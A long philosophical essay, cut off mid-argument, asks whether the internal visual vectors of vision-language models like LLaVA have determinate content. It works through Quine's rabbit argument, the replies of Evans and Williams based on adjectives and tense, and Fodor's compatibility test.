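# Determinacy of content in the internal visual representations of multimodal AI models

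## What the question is, and how an image becomes text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. In between, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, which researchers commonly describe as representing things in the image, such as an edge, a patch of fur or an animal. Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes an internal state of a person or an animal about one thing rather than another, and whether anything does. The same questions arise for the vectors. Perhaps nothing settles whether a given vector is about a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a rabbit-shaped region of an image, even when the word "rabbit" in the model's output is about rabbits and nothing else.

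A user gives a VLM a photograph of a white rabbit on a lawn, asks what is in the image and gets the caption "a white rabbit". Engineers know in outline how the model turns the photograph into the caption, and much of the philosophical difficulty comes from the details.

### From photograph to caption

Several experiments on this subject use a model from the LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) family. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described the first of these models in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It joins CLIP, an existing image model that learned from pairs of images and texts, to Vicuna, an existing language model for chat.

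The software cuts the photograph's pixels into square patches, which are 14 pixels on a side in the version of CLIP that LLaVA uses. The successor model, LLaVA-1.5, presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), works on images 336 pixels square, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. If the rabbit fills much of the frame, no single patch contains the whole rabbit. One patch may show its eye, and another only white fur.

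The vision encoder (here CLIP) turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other patches into each vector, so by the end the vector at the eye's position also depends on the ears and the lawn. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, reports that LLaVA-1.6 takes its vectors from the second-to-last layer and drops the extra vector that CLIP uses to summarize the whole image. The language model therefore receives a grid of vectors, none of which represents the whole image on its own.

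The projection then converts the encoder's vectors into new vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, it is one multiplication, H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is a matrix of learned numbers, and H holds the new vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small neural network instead of the matrix. The vectors in H are the visual tokens. They are part of the same input sequence as the vectors for the words of the user's question.

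The language model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole caption is a product:

P("a white rabbit" | image, question) = P("a" | image, question) × P("white" | image, question, "a") × P("rabbit" | image, question, "a white")

At the last step, the model assigns some probability to every item in its vocabulary, including "bunny" and "hare". It produces "rabbit" either because that word has the highest probability or because a random draw weighted by the probabilities selects it. The noun depends on both the image and the word "white", which the model has just produced.

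Researchers partly know how information gets from the image positions to the noun. Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* describes an experiment in which Zhi Zhang's group blocked attention between image positions and text positions. Blocking it in the early layers of the language model made the answers substantially worse. Early layers therefore seem to copy information from the image into the positions of the question, and later layers seem to compute the answer from the combined information. Trott warns that nobody knows how far the result applies to other models.

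Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only W, using about 595,000 pairs of images and captions, so that the visual tokens would lead the language model to reproduce the captions. In the second, they also adjusted the language model, using 158,000 pieces of conversation, description and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had generated these from captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects. In both stages, the training error came only from the words of the answer. The encoder stayed fixed throughout, so LLaVA's captions had no part in shaping CLIP's vectors. The captions could still help determine what those vectors represent if content depends on later use, but not if it depends only on the encoder's own history.

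Other models don't divide the work this way. The roadmap *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls the assembly of separate modules late fusion, and contrasts it with early fusion, in which one network processes images and words together as tokens from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on images and text in one stream, again with the error computed only on text tokens. According to *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026), Fuyu-8B feeds raw patches straight into the language network, while Chameleon turns the image into discrete tokens that share one stream with the words. In NEO-ov, which Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Pixels to Words*, two light layers turn each region of 32 by 32 pixels into one visual token, and a single network initialized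 from an existing language model does the rest.

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most models still have a pretrained encoder. They compared the designs using the same total compute. An encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. A model with no encoder did worse at questions about images, even after they added 0.4 billion parameters to make up for the missing encoder. But modules reserved for image tokens worked about as well inside the early layers of the language model as in a separate encoder in front of it. So one cannot always treat the encoder's output as the visual state whose content is in question. In a native model, the visual states are the vectors at image positions in whichever layer one examines, and by the later layers they may have a good deal of linguistic information mixed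 in.

### Vehicle and content

*Use and usability* (2026) compares how philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science use the word "representation". It starts from the idea of an internal state that has content or meaning, or that stands in for something else. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of activation. The content is what the representation is about, or what it represents as being the case.

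The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies the distinction to neural networks and shows how easily the term "feature" can be used for both things it separates. In one influential paper on image classifiers, features are mostly things inside the network, connected by weights, but occasionally they are things in the image, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. Which part of the network carries information about an animal is a separate question from whether that part is about dogs or only about fluffy-looking things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, that talk of features also hides differences among contents, since a network might represent an object, a property or a relation. It might also represent a whole proposition, such as "the rabbit is white", which can be true or false, unlike "rabbit" or "white"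 alone.

The vehicles in the rabbit case are definite, since anyone with the model can print every number in the vector at the position of the left ear. Any indeterminacy is in what those numbers represent.

### Quine's rabbit

The classic argument that content can be indeterminate comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). The main theme of its second chapter is what the preface calls a "systematic indeterminacy" in translation. Quine imagines a linguist who arrives among speakers of an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine objects that the evidence fits other translations equally well.

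*Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) describes three kinds of thing that "Gavagai" might apply to. It might apply to whole enduring rabbits, which Quine regarded as extended through time as well as space, from birth to death. It might apply to rabbit stages, each of which is the whole animal at a single instant. Or it might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear, a foot, or the left half. Philosophers call this a question about the division of reference, meaning what counts as one instance of a general term. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also a rabbit stage and undetached rabbit parts, so a speaker who says "Gavagai" in the presence of one says it in the presence of all three. Pointing does not settle the question, because a finger aimed at the rabbit is also aimed at its parts.

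The linguist cannot settle at the start what "gavagai" refers to by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The encyclopedia article *Quine Willard van Orman* explains that to ask this, the linguist must already have translated the native words for "same", "this" and "that", and those translations rest on the same kind of hypotheses as the translation of "gavagai". A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" can translate the word for "same" as "belongs to the same animal as" and get the same answers as one who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit".

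Williams explains why the rabbit case has outlasted more extravagant ones. Some philosophers have argued that nothing prevents "London" from referring to any object whatever. One can resist that argument by requiring a causal connection between a word and what it refers to. This requirement does not help with the rabbit case, because whatever is causally connected to a rabbit is typically also connected to its stages and parts. Gareth Evans replied that adjectives such as "white" can help rule out stages and parts as referents, but this reply requires a language with adjectives.

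Quine wrote about speakers, so applying his argument to the vectors of a VLM extends it, though fairly naturally. Glanzberg, in *Quine on Reference and Quantification*, stresses that for Quine the one-word sentence "Gavagai" pairs a kind of observable situation with a willingness to assent, and does not yet refer to anything. Reference begins to emerge only with general terms, such as "apple", whose mastery requires a grasp of what makes one apple. A direction in CLIP's vectors that became active whenever a photograph contained a rabbit would also pair a kind of input with a response. If that is all it does, Quine's reasons for denying that the sentence refers apply to the direction too.

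But Quine's argument applies to words as well as to the vectors. He thought that nothing settles the division of reference even for the English word "rabbit". Anyone who holds that the inner state is indeterminate but the output word is determinate has to accept his argument about the state while resisting it about the word.

### Five things that get called indeterminate

In the strict sense, content is indeterminate when no fact settles which of several candidates is correct. Writers use the word, and related words such as "ambiguous", for a wider range of cases, at least five of which come up with VLMs.

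Division of reference is the case just described. Suppose the photograph of the white rabbit activates a certain direction in the encoder. That direction might represent rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. If Quine's argument carries over, this is indeterminacy in the strict sense. The stage reading is slightly more plausible here than in the linguist's case, because an encoder trained on still photographs has only received images of rabbits at single instants, while the linguist's informants lived among rabbits and could follow one across a field.

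A different problem is which stage of the causal chain the vector is about. Light reflects off the rabbit's fur, reaches a sensor and becomes a file of pixels, and the model computes the vector from those pixels. The vector might be about the rabbit, a rabbit-shaped surface or a pattern in the image. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes this problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dogs cause a certain brain state, but so do the light they reflect and the image on the retina, so the fact that dogs cause the state doesn't explain why it is about dogs.

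Unlike Quine's candidates, the candidates here do not always occur together. A plastic rabbit has the surface without the animal, and a computer-generated picture has the pattern without the surface. But testing the vector on a plastic rabbit does not settle the dispute. If the vector responds, one party can say that it correctly represents a rabbit-shaped surface, and the other that it misrepresents the plastic object as a rabbit. They agree on how the vector responds but not on which responses are errors. Fodor calls this difficulty the disjunction problem. The content is indeterminate in the strict sense unless some fact, which a theory of content might supply, settles which responses are errors.

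The duck-rabbit is a line drawing that people see alternately as a duck and as a rabbit, with the duck's bill serving as the rabbit's ears. Ludwig Wittgenstein made it famous in philosophy, and it has recently become a test image for VLMs. Agate found features for both animals active in the encoder, and *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) reports that rotating the drawing shifted a LLaVA model's preference between the two words. These findings don't establish indeterminacy in the strict sense, which would require that no fact settles which content a state has. The drawing is ambiguous, but a state it produces might still have a definite content, such as "duck", "rabbit", both at once, or something neutral like "outline of an animal's head". Even if the content were definitely "rabbit", Quine's question about stages and parts would remain.

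Content can also be settled but coarse. In *Perceiving Indeterminately*, Bence Nanay gives the example of a scarlet dress on a chair before sunrise. As the room gets lighter, a person sees the dress first as reddish, then as bright red, and finally as scarlet. Nanay describes this change using a distinction from metaphysics between determinable and determinate properties. Red is a determinable property and scarlet is one of its determinates, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Anything red must be some particular shade of red, but a person can represent it as red without representing a particular shade, as when they hear that a friend bought a red dress. On Nanay's view, perception does this all the time. It attributes only very determinable properties outside the small central area of sharp vision, and attention works by making the attributed properties more determinate.

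Nanay calls such content indeterminate, but "unspecific" is a better name. The content is not indeterminate in the strict sense, because there is a fact about what the state attributes to the dress, namely redness of no particular shade. A photograph of the white rabbit taken at dusk might likewise produce a vector with the settled but unspecific content "some pale animal". Unspecific content may well be common in VLMs. Diao and colleagues complain that encoders such as CLIP, which are trained mainly to match images with texts, keep the general meaning of a scene and discard texture and fine spatial structure.

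John Morrison and Jessie Munton, who oppose Nanay, describe the dress in terms of probability. They hold that a perceptual state assigns a degree of confidence to a proposition such as "the dress is scarlet", and that this confidence rises as the light gets brighter. The probability might belong to the attitude (70 per cent confidence that the dress is scarlet) or to the content (that there is a 70 per cent chance that the dress is scarlet). Nanay replies that perception has to represent determinable properties anyway, so there is no need to add probabilities. Morrison objects that at dusk some shades seem likelier than others, whereas a determinable such as "reddish" would seem to favour none. Nanay answers that representing a determinable can involve favouring some shades. Someone who hears of a red armchair and pictures it will favour the shades of armchairs they have seen before, and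 perception can do the same. Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, rejects both accounts because neither fits what vague experiences are like, but this objection does not obviously apply to a system that may have no experiences.

Whichever side is right about people, graded probability is different from strict indeterminacy. A model that gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.8 and "hare" 0.15 divides most of the probability between two words, each of which could still have a settled meaning. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes treating a representation's ambiguity as the spread of a probability distribution over its interpretations, with an even spread counting as high ambiguity. The same distinction applies here, though more subtly. If all the probability falls on the interpretation "rabbit", the representation counts as unambiguous, but this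 leaves open Quine's question of whether "rabbit" in the list of interpretations applies to rabbits or to their undetached parts.

### Indeterminate, or just unknown?

A vector's content may be determinate even when a researcher doesn't know what it is. Suppose a direction responds to the photograph, but the researcher can't tell whether it tracks rabbits or white fur. Testing it on a picture of a white fur rug and a picture of a brown rabbit would remove much of that ignorance.

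*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers puzzling over a machine's outputs with Quine's linguist, but overlooks this difference. Its candidates for the meaning of "gavagai" include the rabbit's ears, whiskers and entire head, which a linguist could rule out by waiting for a rabbit with its head down a hole. Quine's candidates, such as undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages, are harder to rule out because they are present whenever a rabbit is.

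Researchers studying an open model such as LLaVA are better placed than any field linguist, because they can record and alter every activation. If even these methods failed to separate two candidate contents, Quine would conclude that no fact separates them, but his conclusion rests on a premise that many reject. As Glanzberg explains, Quine was a behaviourist about language, who held that meaning contains nothing beyond what overt behaviour in observable circumstances reveals. Without that premise, a fact could separate the candidates even if no test did. The fact might lie in the model's history, or in a relation that no one has thought to examine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* leaves open whether a vector has its content through its relation to inputs, its relation to outputs or a structural match with some part of the world. So a researcher might know everything about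 a vector's causes and effects and still not know its content, because they lack the right theory.

Interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, often uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. If a probe for "contains a rabbit" succeeds, the activations carry that information. But this does not show that they represent rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts, because a probe for "contains an undetached rabbit part" would be trained on the same photographs with the same labels, and so would be the same probe. Landau and Keren argue more generally that correlation alone does not determine which content a representation has. They also cite a mathematical result that larger models offer more room for accidental correlations.

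A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Agate's has 65,536 features, with 32 active at a time. The autoencoder provides candidate vehicles, and the researcher assigns their contents by labeling each feature according to the images that activate it. Agate chose features by how well they separated, for example, pictures of ducks from pictures of rabbits. This procedure can distinguish "duck" from "rabbit", but it was not designed to distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit stage".

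Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. If adding a "rabbit" direction changes the caption from "duck" to "rabbit", the direction can help cause the word, which a probe cannot establish. Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In examples from *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an attempt to replace "cat" with "dog" at selected patches left the caption unchanged when the image encoder was CLIP, but the same kind of intervention worked with another encoder, DINOv2. The failure does not establish that CLIP's patches carry no information about cats. A successful intervention shows how the language model uses a direction, which settles the direction's content only on theories that make content depend on use.

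### The claim

With these distinctions in place, the claim at issue has three parts:

1. Some of a VLM's inner visual states lack determinate content: no fact settles which of several candidates, such as rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, they are about.
2. The word "rabbit" in the model's output has determinate content: it applies to rabbits and to nothing else.
3. The states in part 1 are among the causes of the word in part 2.

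No single work seems to defend all three together, and the main philosophical arguments for and against the first two are about human language and thought.

Part 1 is weaker than it may look, because it allows that the states have content. A vector could be determinately about something to do with rabbits, and determinately not about fire engines, while nothing settled which of the remaining candidates it was about. An ambiguous drawing, a coarse content or a spread of probabilities would not be enough to establish Part 1. Part 2 is the one Quine himself would have rejected. Part 3 is the least controversial, since steering and the blocking of attention both show that visual states affect the words.

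The three parts are consistent only if the word in the caption has a source of content besides the vectors, such as the way human speakers use the word, or the way the language model combines it with other words like "white". In general, a cause need not share the properties of its effect. The camera's lens also helped to cause the caption, and nobody expects the lens to refer to rabbits. The vectors are a harder case because it is natural to think that the word gets its meaning from them, since the model produces "rabbit" because it has represented a rabbit. If the word has no other source of content, it leaves unsettled whatever the vectors leave unsettled, and parts 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

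## How adjectives test what "rabbit" applies to

The output word "rabbit" may get content from the way it combines with other words. The philosopher Gareth Evans developed this idea as an objection to Quine in "Identity and Predication" (1975). Anyone who proposes that "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts must also say what "white" applies to, and "white rabbit" must then be true in the circumstances where speakers accept it.

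Calvo Garzon (1999) defends Quine in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* but takes Evans's objection seriously, because it relies only on the behavioural evidence that Quine accepts. Quine therefore cannot dismiss it as an appeal to hidden meanings.

Evans was writing about human speakers. His argument extends fairly easily to the words of a VLM's caption, which combine in phrases like "a white rabbit", but how it extends to the vectors is less clear because they may not combine in that way.

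### A brown rabbit with a white foot

Suppose the only animal on the lawn is a brown rabbit with one white foot. For simplicity, we can divide it into four parts: the head, the trunk (including the other legs), the tail and the white foot. An English speaker who saw this animal would deny that there is a white rabbit on the lawn.

Suppose "rabbit" applies to each of the four parts and not to the whole animal, and "house" likewise applies to parts of houses. "There is a white rabbit" is true if there is at least one thing that both "white" and "rabbit" apply to. Williams sets out three views Evans considered about what "white" applies to.

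On the obvious interpretation, "white" applies to white things. If "rabbit" applies to parts of rabbits, then "There is a white rabbit" is true when an almost entirely brown rabbit has a white foot, because both words apply to the foot.

If "white" applied only to parts of white rabbits, the sentence would correctly be false, because there are no white rabbits on the lawn and so "white" would apply to none of the four parts. But "There is a white house" would also be false in front of every white house, because no part of a white house is part of a white rabbit.

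One might then let "white" apply to parts of white things in general. That handles the case of the house, but the brown rabbit's white foot is itself a white thing, and its claws are parts of it. Even undivided, the foot counts as a part of itself under the usual convention in the theory of parts and wholes. So something again falls under both words, and the brown rabbit still counts as a white one.

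| What "white" applies to | "There is a white rabbit", said of the brown rabbit with a white foot | "There is a white rabbit", said of an entirely white rabbit | "There is a white house", said of a white house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White things | True (wrong) | True | True |
| Parts of white rabbits | False | True | False (wrong) |
| Parts of white things | True (wrong) | True | True |

A VLM could make the mistake in the first row. The vector at the foot's position might contain both a direction that responds to white and one that responds to rabbits. If the language model produced "a white rabbit" whenever one position contained both, it would miscaption this animal.

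Evans admitted at the end of his paper that an ingenious person might still find a rival that worked. Christopher Hookway suggested letting the meaning of "white" depend on the noun next to it. In the version that Calvo Garzon corrects and defends, "white" applies to undetached parts of white rabbits when it occurs with "rabbit", and to white things everywhere else. This gives the right results for both the brown rabbit and the white house, but it does so by letting "house" apply to whole houses. If every noun applied to parts, the theory would need another clause for cats, another for sheets of paper, and so on indefinitely.

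Evans also gives the example of a rabbit that is partly red and partly green. If "partly red rabbit" applies to red rabbit parts and "partly green rabbit" to green ones, then "partly red and partly green rabbit" applies only to a part that is red and green at once. Calvo Garzon instead lets the whole phrase apply to any rabbit part that itself contains a red part and a green part. This seems to work, but it needs several more clauses to cover the different expressions that can follow "partly".

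### Boundaries

Evans also had a positive account of why "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits. Quine thought that only plurals, numerals and words like "same" could reveal how a noun divides its reference. Evans thought that simple adjective-noun combinations reveal it before any of those appear.

Calvo Garzon explains the argument by comparing ways "white" and "rabbit" might combine. A speaker will accept "White here and rabbit here" if a rabbit is next to a white fence. A closer combination would require a good-sized patch of what the speaker sees to be both white and rabbit. But this overlap is still not enough for "white rabbit". Evans imagined several rabbits that are white only on their tails, arranged so that the tails form one continuous white patch. The speaker sees a good deal of white rabbit fur, but nobody would say that there is a white rabbit. Speakers accept "white rabbit" only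 when the white is spread in the right way within the boundaries of a single animal.

So it matters to speakers where one rabbit ends and the next begins, and an explanation of how they use "white rabbit" has to mention those boundaries. Evans concluded that a predicate applies to the things whose spatial and temporal boundaries its users are sensitive to. Williams reads him as deriving this principle from the more basic principle that a theory of meaning should be simple.

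I think the tails do establish that speakers keep track of single rabbits.

That "rabbit" applies to single rabbits is a further claim. Someone who thinks it applies to parts can accept the boundaries and use them to say which parts belong together, as Williams's formal theory of parts does. Likewise, a VLM that correctly rejected the caption "a white rabbit" for the picture of the tails would be tracking where each animal ends, but this would not settle whether its word, or any of its vectors, applied to animals or to their parts.

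### Rabbit stages and tense

Colour adjectives are no help against rabbit stages, because a stage is white whenever the rabbit is. Evans appealed to tense instead.

A rabbit that ran across the lawn is now sitting still. Its present stage lasts only an instant and does no running, so a stage theorist has to explain how "was running" can be true of it. The theorist could say that a stage satisfies "running" if any stage of the same rabbit does, but then the rabbit would be running at every moment of its life. Or the theorist could say that a stage satisfies "was running" if an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. But if the rabbit died in mid-stride, "A rabbit was running" is still true, even though the rabbit has no later stage for "was running" to apply to.

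Crispin Wright and Mark Richard both replied in 1997 that the sentence has two readings:

- ∃x WAS(x is running): there is now a rabbit that was running.
- WAS ∃x(x is running): at some past time, there was a rabbit running.

The rabbit's death is a problem only for the reading that requires a rabbit to exist now. The other reading requires that a rabbit stage was running at the time of the run, and one was. Williams finds this reply convincing, and it does seem to remove Evans's objection.

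Williams also considers a problem about counting. If one rabbit spends Tuesday in a hutch, the hutch contains infinitely many rabbit stages that day but only one rabbit. He proposes counting stages of the same rabbit as one.

"John read *War and Peace* yesterday" is harder to account for. John didn't read the whole book at any single instant, and for the sentence to be true, it isn't enough that he was reading it at some instant or that he finished it yesterday. Williams therefore adds a clause that lets predicates like "read *War and Peace*" apply to a stage relative to an interval of time, while "rabbit" can keep its original clause.

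### Stage theory and dot theory

Williams complains that nobody in this debate had written out the rival readings in detail, and he writes them out for a fragment of English that includes quantifiers and tense. In worm theory, "rabbit" applies to animals extended through time. In stage theory it applies to stages of those animals, and in dot theory to undetached rabbit parts that have no parts of their own.

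Stage theory (before the amendment for intervals) and dot theory have the same rule for predication. Let |n| be the thing that the name n stands for, and |F| the set of things that the predicate F applies to. Then:

"n is F" is true if and only if |n| is a member of |F|.

The theories differ in how they connect a stage or a dot with the rest of the rabbit. Stage theory uses a temporal counterpart relation, Ct, which holds between stages of the same rabbit. "At time t′, n is F" is true if some stage at t′ is a temporal counterpart of |n| and is a member of |F|. Dot theory adds a positional counterpart relation, Cp, which holds between parts of the same rabbit at a single time, and a matching rule for places:

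"At place p′, n is F" is true if and only if there is a dot d at p′ such that Cp(|n|, d) and d is a member of |F|.

On this theory, a rabbit extends across part of the lawn because the dot has counterparts at other places, just as a stage has a past because it has counterparts at earlier times.

Williams answers Evans with his rule for "white":

d is a member of |white| if and only if the whole made up of d and its positional counterparts has a white outer surface.

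We can pretend that the brown rabbit's four parts are dots. "Rabbit" applies to the head, trunk, tail and foot. Each is a counterpart of the others, so any one of them and its counterparts together make up the entire rabbit. The rabbit's outer surface is mostly brown, so "white" applies to none of the four, not even the foot, and "There is a white rabbit" is false. If someone dyes the whole animal white, "white" applies to all four and the sentence is true.

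This account also gives the right result for the white house, because the noun determines which counterpart relation applies. With "house", the counterparts of a wall are the other parts of the house. With "foot", the white foot in the four-part example has no counterpart besides itself, so "There is a white foot" is true. The same foot therefore falls under "white" in "white foot" but not in "white rabbit". Hookway's approach needed a new clause for each noun, whereas this one uses a single rule for "white" and a counterpart relation for each noun.

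The rule about places also needs this flexibility. Suppose the rabbit is called Clover, and the name stands for its head. "At the place of the foot, Clover is white" ought to be true. The rule takes us from the head to its counterpart at that place, the foot. But if "white" still uses the relation for rabbits, it does not apply to the foot, and the sentence is false. For the sentence to be true, "white" has to switch to the relation for feet in the middle of it. Williams allows such switches and compares them to saying "Now is not... now" slowly enough for the two occurrences of "now" to pick out different times. The same kind of switch could also let dot theory handle "partly white and partly brown", since the rabbit would be white at one place and brown at another, without any single part being both.

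Once switches are allowed, "Something is both white all over and mostly brown" is true in at least one context. The foot is white all over considered as a foot, and mostly brown considered as a rabbit. Williams defends this result by comparing it with a puzzle about a statue that a sculptor made 35 years ago from clay that is millions of years old. In stage theory, the statue's present stage is also the clay's present stage, so one thing can be both 35 years old and millions of years old, depending on whether we trace its past as a statue or as clay. Williams advises stage theorists to accept this, and to explain that ordinary contexts don't make us switch in mid-sentence. The claim about the two ages sounds acceptable to him when it includes the words "qua statue" and "qua lump of clay".

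Williams is less confident about pairs of nouns. He says Jerry Fodor's argument about "rabbit" and "ear" raises a serious problem for dot theory, though he still thinks the theory is generally successful. He finds no corresponding problem for stage theory. He judges that stage theory and worm theory predict the same assent and dissent in all but unusual contexts, and that the case for indeterminacy between them looks strong.

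If he is right, adjectives cannot by themselves give the word "rabbit" in a caption the determinate content that part 2 of the claim requires. At most, they count against the interpretation on which it applies to undetached parts. His theories assume that worms, stages and dots all exist, and someone could reject that assumption. But, as Williams points out, someone who accepts all three and also believes in enduring rabbits distinct from them still has to explain why "rabbit" picks out the enduring animals.

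### Can simplicity break the tie?

Even if several readings fit everything speakers say, one might be simpler than the others. The obvious way to measure simplicity is to count the basic notions each theory needs. Worm theory needs no counterpart relation, stage theory needs the temporal one, and dot theory needs both the temporal and the positional one.

Williams doesn't think the temporal relation is much of an extra burden. Everyone who believes in lasting rabbits needs some account of which stages belong to the same rabbit, and the relation expresses just that. The same could be said of parts, though Williams notes that similarity, which may help to unite a rabbit's successive stages, is little help in uniting its parts at one time, since an ear doesn't look much like a foot.

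Worm theory also needs two rules for predication, because "rabbit" applies to the whole worm while "white" applies to its momentary stages. Williams notes the odd consequence that, strictly speaking, nothing is both white and a rabbit. Evans's test assumed that a white rabbit is one thing to which both words apply, so worm theory doesn't pass the test in that simple form either, and gets the right results only through its special rule for predicates like "white". This makes it hard to argue that stage theory is less simple than worm theory. Dot theory is in a weaker position, because almost all of its predicates apply to different things in different contexts.

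The simplicity of a written theory may also be a poor guide to what speakers mean. Evans later proposed that the structure of a theory of meaning should match the causal structure of speakers' abilities. Calvo Garzon describes Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory has an axiom for each sentence. Another has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. If a speaker loses one sentence after a stroke but keeps the other 99, this supports the theory with a hundred axioms. If the speaker also loses the other sentences that contain the same name or the same predicate, this supports the theory with 21.

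This test could count against Hookway's rule. If speakers have one ability for "white" beside "rabbit" and another for "white" elsewhere, damage could remove one and leave the other. A researcher could try this on a VLM by disabling parts of the language model and checking whether "white rabbit" and "white house" fail together. Joint failure would not count against dot theory, which has a single rule for "white".

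Wright argued that simplicity matters for a different reason. In most sciences, the more complicated of two theories may be the true one, because reality may be complicated. But Quine denied that there is any reality about meaning beyond what speakers do. Wright argued that, in that case, nothing could make the simplest adequate theory false, and we should count it as true because it is the best theory. Quine agreed that we should use the ordinary translation because it is convenient, but he did not think that its convenience made it true.

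Calvo Garzon replies that Wright's position undermines itself. Wright holds that if a subject deals with robust facts, any disagreement about it must involve a mistake, apart from cases of vagueness and the like. Comedy does not meet this condition, because two people can disagree about whether Buster Keaton is funnier than Charlie Chaplin without either being mistaken. But if simplicity makes a theory of meaning true, anyone who prefers the complicated theory is mistaken. Meaning would then meet the condition, which suggests that there are robust facts about it, contrary to Wright's starting assumption. The reply is not conclusive, because Wright treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient for robust facts. Calvo Garzon therefore has to add that a subject that meets the condition deals with robust facts unless there is some reason to think otherwise.

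The ordinary reading may not be the only simple one, and Calvo Garzon claims to have a rival that is just as simple in structure. One might try to construct such a rival by supposing that "rabbit" applies only to undetached parts that make up 99 per cent of a rabbit, and "white" applies to white things. The white foot of the brown rabbit in Evans's argument is then too small to count, so "There is a white rabbit" is false without any special rule for "white". Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, also asks whether virtues such as simplicity can discredit rival theories that fit the same evidence, and claims only to have sharpened the old puzzles into new ones.

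Wright has another criterion, psychological simplicity, which concerns the minds of speakers. Calvo Garzon thinks this criterion would threaten his rival reading if people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine as words do. The symbol for "undetached rabbit part" would then presumably contain the symbol for "rabbit", so someone who meant "undetached rabbit part" would need everything it takes to think about rabbits, and more.

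But the mind may not work that way. Calvo Garzon considers the recurrent networks of the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, which process a sentence one word at a time and feed their previous internal state back in with each new word. One learned to predict how sentences continue, and in doing so came to represent similar words by similar patterns of activation. Such a network need not contain a symbol for "rabbit" inside a longer symbol for "undetached rabbit part". Calvo Garzon argues that if human cognition resembles such a network, neither reading is psychologically simpler.

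That conclusion depends on a conjecture about people. With a VLM, we know that the states are patterns of activation, although models like LLaVA use attention to earlier tokens where Elman's networks pass along a single state. Changing the label of a direction from "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part" makes the label longer but doesn't change the direction or add to the model's computation. An argument from psychological simplicity would have to be based on a difference in the computation itself. For example, a model might compute a state for each whole animal from the states for its parts, and combine only the whole-animal state with colours. That would be some evidence against interpreting its states as being about parts, but not against interpreting them as being about stages, because a stage is a whole animal too.

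## How combined predicates might fix the content of thought

Jerry Fodor made an argument about thoughts similar to Evans's argument about spoken words. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he accepted that causes alone cannot determine whether a thought is about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, but proposed that the way a thinker combines predicates can. He and his critics were discussing human minds, so applying the proposal to a neural network extends it.

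### Why causes are not enough

Fodor thought that the content of a simple inner symbol is the information it carries. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, given in *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020), a symbol carries information about dogs if and only if it is a law of nature that dogs cause the symbol to occur. Philosophers write such symbols in capitals, so DOG is the symbol for dogs.

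The definition has to deal with the disjunction problem. A donkey in poor light may also cause someone to think HORSE, and the definition must count that as an error. Fodor replied that donkeys cause HORSE only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it even if donkeys did not. So HORSE is about horses, and applying it to a donkey is an error.

This reply works only if there are two connections and one could survive without the other. But rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together. A severed foot is no exception because it has been detached, and neither is a visible ear when the rest of the rabbit is hidden. Fodor conceded that any law connecting rabbits with RABBIT comes with a law connecting undetached rabbit parts with RABBIT. Neither law seems to depend on the other in the way that the donkeys' effect depends on the horses' effect.

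The two contents are still different. Brook and Stainton (1997) point out in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that a rabbit is more than an undetached part of a rabbit, so nothing fits both descriptions.

Fodor's remedy depends on predicates that can fit one concept and exclude the other. Rabbits and their undetached parts always occur together, but an ear can be an undetached rabbit part and cannot be a rabbit. No predicate separates the concepts TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL, which Jacob discusses, in this way. Every figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa, so anything that excludes one concept excludes the other. Someone who sorts triangles from rectangles therefore makes the same piles as someone who sorts three-sided figures from rectangles.

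### The compatibility test

Fodor explained the test with triangles and their parts, but it is easier to follow with rabbits and ears. Suppose a thinker has a symbol RABBIT, which occurs when rabbits are present, and a symbol EAR, which occurs when ears are present.

1. The causal connections leave open whether RABBIT applies to rabbits or to their undetached parts, and whether EAR applies to ears or to their undetached parts.
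2. Suppose both symbols apply to parts. The tip of a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of an ear and also an undetached part of a rabbit. If A stands for the tip, "A is a rabbit and A is an ear" is true.
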